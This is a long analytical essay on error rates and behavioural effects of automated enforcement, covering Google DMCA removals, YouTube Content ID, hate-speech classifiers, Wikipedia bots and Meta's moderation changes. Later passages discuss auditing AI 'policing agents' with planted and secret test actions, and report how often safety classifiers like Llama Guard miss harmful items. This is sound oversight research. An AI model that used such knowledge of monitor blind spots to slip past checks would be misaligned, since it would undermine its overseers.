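In 2025, rights holders asked Google to remove more than five billion web addresses from its search results. Software sends most of these requests, and software probably handles most of them at Google too, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article from TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright and piracy. Google removed about 54% of the addresses. Another 35% were not in its index, and Google put them on a list to keep them out of future results. About 8% were duplicates of earlier requests, and Google took no action on the remaining 3%.

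The 3% of requests that Google refused, about 150 million, may understate the share that were wrong. For more than 40% of the addresses, Google had nothing new to remove, and it refused about 5% of the rest. The refusals also include only the errors that Google noticed. TorrentFreak finds that Google usually notices when a request targets a well-known site such as Wikipedia or *The New York Times*, so mistakes about obscure sites are more likely to lead to removals.

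Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, dominates the total, with more than 3.2 billion of the reported addresses. TorrentFreak considers it accurate because it concentrates on a small set of sites that offer pirated books. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to other senders' accuracy. A company that sent a million requests, all of them wrong, would raise it by only 0.02 percentage points. The owner of a marketplace for AI agents would face the same problem if many companies could file complaints, and would need a separate error rate for each complainant.

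### Why so few people dispute a Content ID claim

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works, and says the high success rate shows that uploaders have "real recourse". It has some evidence for this view, since objections seem to be more common where there is more abuse. Only approved companies can use Content ID, while anyone can request a removal through YouTube's public web form. In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected 6% of the videos reported through the form as likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal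 tools. Uploaders filed counter-notices against 7.5% of the removals made through the form, compared with less than 2% for the more restricted tools.

Many objections are also weak. YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the rights holder. It rejected most of the others because they lacked legally required details or gave no valid reason. For example, one uploader explained that "I gave credit to the copyright owner".

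But how often people object also depends on what they stand to lose. A removal request takes the video down, whereas in over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, rights holders chose to earn money from the video. An uploader who never expected advertising income has little reason to dispute such a claim, even if it is wrong. Comparing claims within Content ID avoids some of this difficulty. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that in 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones. The automatic claims may have been more accurate, but people may also have handled the more debatable cases.

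The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected YouTube's explanation when the company published its first figures in 2021. It argued that uploaders don't dispute claims because they fear that doing so will lead to strikes and the loss of their channel. People who make videos for a living have no comparable site to move to. One music reviewer told EFF about accepting every claim to avoid months of fighting, and losing most or all direct income from the videos as a result.

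YouTube's own figures for July to December 2023 show where uploaders give up.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 | 34% of disputes |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 | 6% of lost disputes |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | |
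| Appeals that the uploader lost | 81,833 | 46% of appeals |
| Lost appeals where the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video | 68,347 | 84% of lost appeals |

Only 6% of uploaders who lost a dispute appealed, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. In 84% of the appeals that YouTube counts as failures, the uploader withdrew or deleted the video. A rights holder who answers an appeal with a takedown request can delay the removal by seven days, during which the uploader can back down and avoid a strike. EFF describes this pressure to back down. Some of these uploaders may instead have realised that they were in the wrong, and the figures don't show how many did so.

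The 67% success rate is also an unreliable measure of error. The company that made the claim decides the dispute, and if it doesn't answer in time, YouTube counts a win for the uploader. A company with thousands of disputes may let valid claims lapse, and some companies may stubbornly uphold bad ones. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021), an article on the legal publisher's blog, goes too far in treating the 2.2 million disputes that uploaders won in the first half of 2021 as the minimum number of unjustified claims, because some of those claims may have been valid ones that lapsed. The article is more convincing when it adds that many people with lawful videos never complain.

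People who dispute claims aren't typical either. Someone who holds a licence is more likely to dispute a claim than someone who uploaded a pirated film, so the 67% cannot be applied to undisputed claims. The reversal rates that independent dispute bodies publish have the same weakness.

YouTube also corrects some mistakes without any dispute. In one case, a news channel submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID as a reference file, and the system then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. When YouTube removes such a file, it releases all the claims that depended on it. One bad file can affect thousands of videos, and the dispute rate may reflect very few of those wrong claims.

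The true error rate could therefore be close to YouTube's optimistic reading or far above it. Suppose all 8.7 million claims overturned in 2025 were mistakes. If everyone with a wrongly claimed video disputed the claim and won, 0.35% of claims were wrong. If only one in ten did, the share was 3.5%, and if only one in fifty did, it was 17%. To tell which figure is closest, someone would have to check claims that nobody disputed, or outsiders would have to test Content ID on material whose copyright status is known.

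Such a check can take fairly little work for the operator of a policing agent. If people review 500 blocked actions chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained, they can estimate a wrong-action share of 5% to within about two percentage points. A second random sample of actions that the policing agent allowed would help to show what it missed, but it would need to be much larger if violations are rare.

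## Outside audits against known answers

Researchers outside the companies have reviewed a random sample of automated copyright notices by hand, and have tested Content ID and moderation classifiers on material whose status they already knew.

### Takedown requests checked by hand

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied takedown notices in Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. The notices from May to October 2013 contained 108 million requests, each typically asking for the removal of one web address. Nearly all concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests, all apparently sent by software, and compared the work named in each with the material at the address.

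In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material was clearly not the work named. One request from Paramount named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but targeted *Anchorman*, and another request was meant for a song by Usher but targeted the film *House of Usher*. Some of these requests may have removed pirated material anyway, since Paramount owned both *Anchorman* and *An Officer and a Gentleman*.

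The 4.2% is about 4.5 million requests in six months. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they use a margin of error that suits percentages near 50%. The usual calculation for a percentage this low gives about 3.6 to 5.5 million.

A larger group, 28.4% of requests, raised legal doubts. The most common problem, in 15.4% of all requests, was that the request didn't meet the legal requirements for a notice, such as identifying the work clearly. Another 7.3% targeted material that might have been fair use, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright. A vague request can still point to a pirated film, so 28.4% is not an error rate. The researchers conclude only that a person should have looked at these requests.

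The 4.2% figure is probably too low. In 26% of cases, the material had disappeared before the reviewers could see it, and they assumed the request was right unless something else suggested otherwise. If those requests were wrong as often as the rest, the true figure could be as high as 5.7%. Google also withheld from the archive some requests it had refused. Google helped fund the study but did not direct its methods or review its results.

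Around that time, Google reported complying with 97.5% of requests. Even if every request it refused had named the wrong work, about another 1.7% of all requests would have contained the same error and still succeeded.

Some senders were clearly not checking their software. One company sent 57,555 requests for links to four file-sharing sites that had closed the year before. But people made mistakes too. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised doubts. One person sent more than half of the sample, and all of those requests were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, 36.8% raised doubts, still a higher share than for the automated requests.

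### How Content ID can match well and enforce badly

A sample of takedown requests leaves out infringements that everyone missed. Researchers measured both wrongful claims and missed infringements in YouTube's Content ID by uploading their own videos. *Out of Tune?* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert) reports in its public abstract that the system claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The detailed figures below come from a fuller version, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), and are provisional because it is still a preliminary draft.

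The videos played music over a blank screen. The researchers kept them private, but Content ID still scanned them. One set contained 30-second extracts from copyrighted commercial recordings. The other contained classical pieces whose copyright had expired, in recordings that the performers or publishers had released under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID claims.

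| Music in the video | Videos | Claimed | Not claimed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings under copyright | 4,000 | 2,186 | 1,814 | 45% missed |
| Classical recordings free to reuse | 790 | 359 | 431 | 45% wrongly claimed |

When Content ID claimed one of the commercial recordings, it named the right work 97.9% of the time, which is its matching accuracy. Enforcement accuracy is how often the system claims what it should and leaves the rest alone. It can be low even when matching accuracy is high, because recognising a song doesn't establish who owns it, whether the copyright has expired or which countries it applies in. Matching accuracy also leaves out every video that received no claim.

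Most of the missed recordings probably had no usable reference file, or had owners who made no claims. In earlier tests, Google engineers found that similar technology could recognise about 90% of the recordings in its database even from short, degraded clips, so technical failure can explain only a small part of a 45% miss rate. For songs of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major labels and 58% of those from independent labels. It claimed the smallest share of obscure independent songs. Only about 7,600 organisations have direct access to Content ID, and a small label usually has to pay an intermediary to use it. Some labels may have decided that the income wasn't worth the fee, in which case the missing claim isn't really an error.

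Wrong rights data explain some of the claims on free classical music. YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires and relies on them to update their entries. Of the 417 claims in the classical set (some videos received several), 122 asserted rights in the composition. Content ID could identify such a piece correctly and still be wrong to claim it. The public abstract's explanation is "copyright trolls", and one organisation, which gave false composers for some works, was named in 81 of the claims, which leaves about four-fifths unexplained.

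The other 295 claims asserted rights in a particular recording, and all of them named the wrong one. A claim might, for example, identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010. The researchers put matching accuracy for these claims at 92.6% because most named the right composition. That standard is too lenient for a recording claim, since the owner of one performance has no rights in anyone else's. Many of the wrongful claims therefore look like matching failures after all, unless the reference files were mislabelled, which the researchers could not check.

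A third test provides clearer evidence of bad rights data. It used 630 compositions from the late 19th and 20th centuries that were all still under copyright in the European Union. Some were free to use in the United States, such as Shostakovich's First Symphony, but others, such as his Fifth, were not. Content ID can limit a claim to certain countries, but 49% of the claims on compositions that were free in the United States applied there anyway, compared with 62% for compositions still under American copyright. Among works by the same composer, the difference was only 6 to 9 percentage points. Owners seem to choose the countries once for a composer or a whole catalogue, without checking each piece.

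The audit's 45% can't be compared directly with YouTube's own figure, that uploaders overturned 0.35% of claims in 2025, because the 45% is a share of free classical recordings and the 0.35% is a share of all claims. If every music upload resembled one of the two sets in the table, the share of wrong claims would depend on the mix. It would be 0.35%, the same share that uploaders overturned, if one upload in 240 were like the classical set, and about 8% if one in ten were. Nobody has published the real mix, so the audit can't give Content ID's overall error rate. It also leaves out licensed music and fair use.

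### Which posts moderation classifiers get wrong

Copyright expiry is usually a matter of fact, but whether a post is hateful can depend on who wrote it and for whom. Auditors of moderation classifiers therefore test them on posts that people have already labelled, and the results are only as reliable as those labels.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services that score text for hate speech, including products from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All five often treated words for groups of people, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate speech and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hateful posts that avoided slurs and names of groups, especially posts aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better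 than the others.

Changing the threshold can't correct both errors when a harmless post about a mosque gets a higher score than a veiled insult. Any threshold low enough to catch the insult also removes the harmless post.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are particularly hard to classify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. None of the models matched these labels reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Four of the models were built for moderation, but this made little difference. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

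The test was in some ways unfair to the models. The labellers were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. The researchers also counted any warning from two of the models as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although the warning might have been about something else in the post.

Dialect can change how a language model rates a text even when the meaning stays the same. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of research, describes an audit in which language models rated sentences as more toxic in African American English than in Standard American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that a model gave the two dialect versions of a text different sentiment labels, such as positive or negative, in 15% to 53% of pairs. Labeling sentiment is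 not the same as removing posts, but a moderation system built on the same models could have the same problem.

An average can hide such a difference. Suppose 5% of permitted posts are in a dialect that a classifier wrongly flags ten times as often as other permitted posts. If its overall false positive rate is 0.1%, the rate for that dialect is about 0.7%. Meta's worldwide precision figures could hide a gap of this size because they aren't broken down by group or dialect.

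Classifiers can also miss many violations. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, general-purpose language models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of harmless items. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. One general-purpose model that raised few false alarms failed to flag a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

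These percentages don't apply to ordinary posts, because a benchmark can contain far more difficult cases than a real website does. Scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), moderation models averaged 0.92 out of 1 on one hate-speech test, by a measure that combines precision and catch rate. On another test, four such models scored between 0.53 and 0.66.

### When equally accurate models disagree

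Two models that are each right about 90% of posts may make exactly the same mistakes, or they may disagree about as many as 20% of posts. In the second case, an operator who replaced one model with the other would see no change in accuracy, but many of the removed posts would belong to different people than before.

The worst case may be rare. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. It found that the number of equally accurate models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. An operator can measure this overlap by running the current and replacement models on the same cases before switching.

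*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that language models agreed with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky 84% to 91% of the time on whether a post was rude. Human moderators agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time. But many posts are easy to judge, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models agreed with each other least on the posts that Bluesky had moderated. When they disagreed, they also tended to cite different rules.

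Sometimes moderation models disagree almost entirely because their rules differ. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three models on the same 258 conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the material, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which therapists' ordinary suggestions can easily fall into. Each model's answers barely changed over five runs of each test, so chance wasn't the cause. A therapy service that switched to Llama Guard from either of the other models would in effect adopt a new rule against specialised advice, perhaps without noticing.

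People also disagree, which limits what any audit can prove. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities. Moderators disputed one case in seven, and almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. An auditor who gives each disputed case a single correct answer will count some reasonable decisions as mistakes. It is safer to have several people judge each case and to report the disputed ones separately.

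An operator also can't count on a model to recognise disputed cases. According to *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a model can be more confident about posts that people disagree about, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. If the operator sends only the model's least confident decisions to human reviewers, the reviewers may never see the cases that most need review.

### What an audit of a policing agent needs

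An auditor could review a random sample of a policing agent's real interventions and also test the agent by planting actions known to be permitted or forbidden among the ordinary ones.

The Content ID audit suggests planting actions in pairs. For example, an agent could delete one file with the owner's permission and an identical file after that permission has expired. A policing agent that blocks both deletions has recognised the action but has ignored the permission or used an out-of-date record of it. Other pairs could keep the action and the permission the same but change the wording of the request or the model behind the agent, which would reveal the kind of bias that the dialect audits looked for.

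The planted actions should look like ordinary work, or the policing agent might treat them differently. They also have to be harmless, as the private videos were. An auditor can use dummy accounts, test payments and copies of databases.

An auditor can estimate a policing agent's catch rate to within about five percentage points by testing it on 400 forbidden actions. Confirming a low false positive rate takes many more tests, using permitted actions. If the agent wrongly blocks none of 3,000 permitted actions, the auditor can be fairly confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. If it blocks 30 out of 30,000, the true rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.14%. These calculations assume the actions are independent, so 3,000 near-copies of one file deletion would show very little.

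The auditor also needs access to the decisions, including decisions to do nothing. Arnórsson and colleagues intercepted the data that YouTube's servers sent to their browser, partly to confirm that Content ID had scanned every video. Without that check, they could have mistaken an unscanned video for one the system had cleared. A policing agent's log should therefore record, for each planted action, whether the agent inspected it, what the agent decided, which rule it applied and what happened next. Outsiders may also need the operator's permission to run a test. YouTube had to raise its usual upload limit for the Content ID audit, and did so through a programme for researchers.

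An audit's results apply only to the model, rules and threshold in use at the time, and operators don't always announce changes. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* describes AI Watchman, a 2025 project that detected unannounced policy shifts by tracking what language models refused to do. An auditor could check for such shifts in a policing agent by repeating the same planted actions at intervals, keeping some of them secret so that the operator can't adjust the agent to pass.

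## What happened when enforcement was switched off, on or changed

An audit can show how often an enforcement bot is right, but not how people respond to it. Vandals may give up or try harder, and newcomers may learn the rules or leave. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare similar people or posts under different enforcement. They can seldom switch enforcement off at random, because that would deliberately leave threats and abuse online. Instead they look for natural experiments, where a breakdown, an arbitrary threshold or a change of policy has already created the comparison.

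### Four outages of ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages to study how Wikipedia coped without its main anti-vandalism bot. Overall, edits that were reverted stayed up almost twice as long. Editors also reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages at first, but they eventually caught up.

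The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by mid-2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of five seconds. Without the bot, readers saw vandalism for longer, but little of the vandalism seems to have stayed permanently. Volunteers had to do the extra work, and the fact that they filled in for a week or two doesn't show that they could have kept it up for a year.

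The outages were not randomly timed, and the amount of vandalism varies, perhaps with school holidays, so an outage could have coincided with an unusual week. Coincidence is a less likely explanation with four outages, but all four happened on one site within six months. Some of the reverts the bot would have made during the outages would also have been mistakes, although probably fewer than one in ten at its error settings.

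For a policing agent, such speed matters most when nobody can undo the violation later.

### Good-faith newcomers who left Wikipedia

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia was driving away well-meaning newcomers by rejecting their first edits, and that software was making the rejection worse.

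The researchers sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Reviewers who couldn't see the dates looked at each newcomer's first session of edits and sorted the newcomers into four groups, from vandals to valuable contributors. The researchers analysed the 1,708 who had at least acted in good faith. They counted a newcomer as having "survived" if the newcomer edited again between two and six months after the first session. They used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of survival varied with rejection, allowing for the year and the number of edits in the first session.

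Newcomers with a reverted edit had 39% lower odds of staying. If the revert came through an algorithmic tool, the odds were a further 88% lower. For a newcomer who would otherwise have had a 20% chance of staying, these estimates imply a chance of about 13% after an ordinary revert and under 2% after a revert made with a tool. But the estimate for tools is very imprecise. Its 95% range runs from almost no additional effect to one that would cut the chance to 0.2%. A separate sample of 100,000 newcomers, which included vandals, gave a much more precise estimate of the additional effect. It was smaller, with tools roughly halving the odds again.

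These are correlations, because nobody decided at random whose edits a person or a tool would revert. Tools pick out the edits that look worst. A newcomer whose first edit resembles vandalism may be less suited to Wikipedia, and less likely to stay, whether or not the edit is reverted. Restricting the sample to people acting in good faith removes vandals but still groups careful writers who use good sources with people who add personal opinions.

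The timing also limits how much of the decline reverts can explain. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who survived fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. If the additional 12% of newcomers would otherwise have survived at the 2006 rate, and every one of them left because of the revert, survival would have fallen by about 3 percentage points instead of 14. Tools made none of the reverts at the start of this period and 40% by 2010, long after most of the fall. Newcomers also had articles deleted, which the 18.2% doesn't count, and a less welcoming atmosphere may have put off people whose own edits survived. Even so, something other than rejection was probably driving people away too.

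The estimate also covers more than enforcement bots. Its "tools" category includes bots that act alone, such as ClueBot NG, and programs that people operate, such as Huggle, which shows a person a queue of suspicious edits and lets them revert each one with a click. Most of the tool-based rejections came from programs that people operate.

How often newcomers got a reply after a revert varied greatly between these programs. When newcomers responded to a revert by writing on the article's discussion page, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, which adds buttons to Wikipedia's ordinary pages, replied 53% of the time on average, and users of Huggle only 7%. None of the main bots could reply, yet 918 newcomers made 2,250 attempts to discuss a revert with one of them.

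A person makes the decision in both Huggle and Twinkle, so human involvement didn't guarantee a response. Huggle's users may have replied less often because they were dealing with worse edits, which deserved fewer replies. But the difference is still a warning for anyone planning to put human reviewers behind a policing agent. If reviewers quickly approve the software's suggestions and nobody answers questions afterwards, the person affected may notice little difference from a bot.

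### Edits just above and below a flag

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measures how strongly software influences the people who make the final decision to revert a Wikipedia edit. The software is a filter that marks suspicious edits with coloured dots on the site's list of recent changes. A model called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1, and the filter adds a dot labelled "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging" when the score passes a threshold.

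Edits that score just above a threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, except that they have a dot. If the share of edits that people revert jumps at that score, the dot is probably the cause, as long as nothing else changes there. The researchers applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They used edits within 0.03 of a threshold and allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase.

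People reverted about 25% of edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and about 47% of those just above it. The table gives the model's averages for different kinds of editor.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
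| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, people reverted unregistered editors about three times as often as registered ones, although ORES had given their edits similar scores. Just above it, the ratio was only about 1.3. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to under 6. People were probably already watching unregistered editors closely, and the dots drew their attention to bad edits by users they would normally have trusted. Treatment became more equal because people reverted many more edits by registered editors, though they also reverted more by unregistered ones.

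Among registered editors, the dots made treatment less equal. Most committed editors create a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, early on, so not having one suggests that an editor is new. Just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, people reverted editors without a page only slightly more often than those with one, but just above it, they did so more than twice as often.

It's harder to tell whether the additional reverts were fair. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered editors at the "likely damaging" threshold, this fell from 3.08% to 2.81% of reverts, which the researchers take as evidence of a lower false positive rate. But a percentage of reverts is closer to the wrong-action share. The dots also raised the number of reverts by half, so undone reverts rose from about 10 to about 14 per 1,000 edits. An unregistered editor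 near that threshold was therefore more likely to receive a revert that a third editor later undid if the edit had a dot.

Most of the additional reverts still went unchallenged, which suggests that the dots mainly helped people find bad edits they would otherwise have missed. But editors not involved in a revert could see the dots too, and may have trusted them. ORES tends to overestimate the risk from unregistered editors, so treating edits with the same score alike is still somewhat unfair to them.

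The study compares edits with and without a dot while the filter is running, so it can't show how introducing the filter changed Wikipedia as a whole. Part of each jump may come from reviewers spending their time on marked edits and neglecting those below the threshold. The result for "very likely damaging" is the least reliable, because bots on some of the sites automatically revert edits above that threshold.

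### Deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook's software can hide or delete comments without waiting for a person. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million English comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from other people unless they changed a setting. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it immediately and warned the person who posted it.

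Facebook also deletes some comments below the threshold, for example after users report them, and leaves up some above it. Crossing the threshold therefore makes deletion more likely but not certain, so the researchers divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. If crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and led to 0.06 fewer violations per user, each deletion would have prevented an average of 0.12 violations.

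The table shows how a deletion changed the later behaviour of users with no recent violations, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Time after deletion | Later comments hidden or deleted | All later comments and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| 14 days | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) |
| 21 days | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) | −4.0 (−9.4 to +1.5) |
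| 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |

In the first week, users just below the threshold made an average of 13 comments and had 0.23 hidden or deleted. Relative to that baseline, a deletion roughly halved violations and cut commenting by about a third. Some of the improvement came from people posting less, since violations per comment fell by only about a quarter.

The evidence is weaker than Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest when they conclude that people went back to posting but continued to break fewer rules. The 28-day counts include the first week, when about 60% of the reduction in violations happened. The 28-day estimate for posting is so uncertain that users may have made anywhere from ten fewer comments to six more.

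Deletion had a similar effect on people with a recent violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day. The researchers left the day of suspension out of the count because people couldn't break the rules while they were unable to post.

In threads with no more than 20 earlier comments, deleting a comment also led to about 0.9 fewer later violations by other people. Similar threads just below the deletion threshold had about 1.5 later violations in total. The deletion probably removed a provocation that people would otherwise have responded to. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, because Facebook doesn't show other users that it has deleted a comment. The researchers found no such effect in longer threads, where any one comment is easier to miss.

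Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour. Deletion may have had a different effect from hiding because it comes with a warning. But hidden comments also had lower scores, and hiding might work better on more serious comments. The study compares deleted comments with ones that were mostly hidden already, so it may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

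A bigger problem is that the study measures rule-breaking by counting comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. Anyone who learned to phrase threats so that the software missed them would appear to have reformed. The study also doesn't separate users who broke the rules from users whose comments Facebook deleted by mistake, for whom being less active on Facebook for a week is a harm caused by enforcement.

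### YouTube with fewer human reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer human reviewers, and the company let its software remove more videos without waiting for human review. It decided to accept more wrongful removals rather than leave more harmful videos online. To limit the harm from wrongful removals, it generally didn't issue strikes for videos that nobody had reviewed.

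YouTube's transparency reports show that it removed about 6 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and more than 11 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube restored about 25% of the appealed videos in the first quarter and about 50% in the second, so restorations roughly quadrupled while removals less than doubled. Later that year, the company returned more of the work to people.

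Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters. That share would have risen if people had only become more willing to complain, so the higher success rate probably reflects less accurate removals. As with Content ID disputes, though, the success rate doesn't measure how many uncontested removals were wrong. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded and which false medical claims YouTube banned, so automation wasn't the only difference between the two quarters.

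### Meta's retreat from automated removal

Meta, by contrast, cut back automated enforcement in January 2025. A month earlier, it had been removing millions of items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam campaigns. Meta still searched automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but began to rely more on users' reports for less severe ones.

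Meta says it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights group SMEX objects that the reduction is partly due to Meta looking for fewer violations, since a company that removes less content will also remove less by mistake.

Meta's own figures support the objection. In December 2024, it estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong. By the third quarter of 2025, the share was just under 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram. That improvement is too small to explain a 75% fall in mistakes. If 100 removals used to include 15 mistakes, and mistakes fell by 75% while 11% of removals were still wrong, Meta would now be making only about 34 removals. About 30 of them would be correct, compared with 85 before. This calculation is rough,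 because the 75% applies to the United States and the later error rates to the whole world.

Meta's figures suggest the change did much less damage than some critics expected. Meta estimates the "prevalence" of harmful content, which is the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and it reported little difference for most types of violation in early 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

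Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports two exceptions. Bullying and harassment increased on Facebook, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. That is an increase of roughly 30% to 50%, though still less than one view in 1,000. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to make fewer enforcement mistakes.

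If prevalence really stayed level elsewhere after Meta cut removals so heavily, the removals it gave up had achieved little, and up to one in five had been mistakes. This is the best argument for the new policy. But Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, so posts that the old rules banned may no longer count as violations. People could then see more of those posts without prevalence rising.

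Later figures are even harder to compare. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose on both platforms for nudity and violent content, and on Facebook for bullying. Meta attributes this largely to changes that included better training for its reviewers. If so, some of the increase may only reflect better counting. Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence in future reports, which could shift the figures again. False positives jumped at the end of 2025, so the reduction in mistakes may not last.

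Meta could have produced better evidence. Some of the changes applied only in the United States at first, so Meta could have compared mistakes and harmful content there with those in other countries over the same months.

### Who leaves and who improves

The Facebook study suggests that people accept a sanction and behave better, while the research on Wikipedia's newcomers suggests that they leave. Both may be right, because the people were in different positions. Many Facebook users have friends and years of habit to bring them back after a deleted comment. A Wikipedia newcomer may have spent only half an hour on the site before a revert. The Facebook study groups users by whether they had recently broken the rules, not by how long they had used the site, so it could easily miss a loss of newcomers.

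*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) covers 200,000 Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted for reasons other than vandalism and 200,000 that nobody had reverted, each by a different person. The researchers compared each editor's work in the week before the edit with the four weeks after it. Editors did less after a revert and were more likely to stop altogether, especially if they were new and a much more experienced editor had reverted them. But those who continued did better work, as measured by how long their words lasted in articles. The researchers estimate that Wikipedia gained more good work from this improvement than it lost through people leaving.

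That estimate covers only four weeks, so it misses most of the loss when a newcomer who might have contributed for ten years leaves after one edit. Editors can also make their words last longer by avoiding controversial articles, which isn't necessarily an improvement. The study didn't single out bots, so the gain may depend on explanations from people that a bot wouldn't have given.

The owners of AI agents can leave after a sanction, as newcomers do, whether or not sanctions deter the agents themselves. A small business trying out an agent on a marketplace may give up if a policing agent wrongly blocks its first three orders. If it leaves without appealing, the marketplace would see no complaint and no further violations, and its figures might even improve. The operator could detect the problem by comparing how often new owners return after an early block with how often they return after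 a similar order that scored just below the threshold for blocking.

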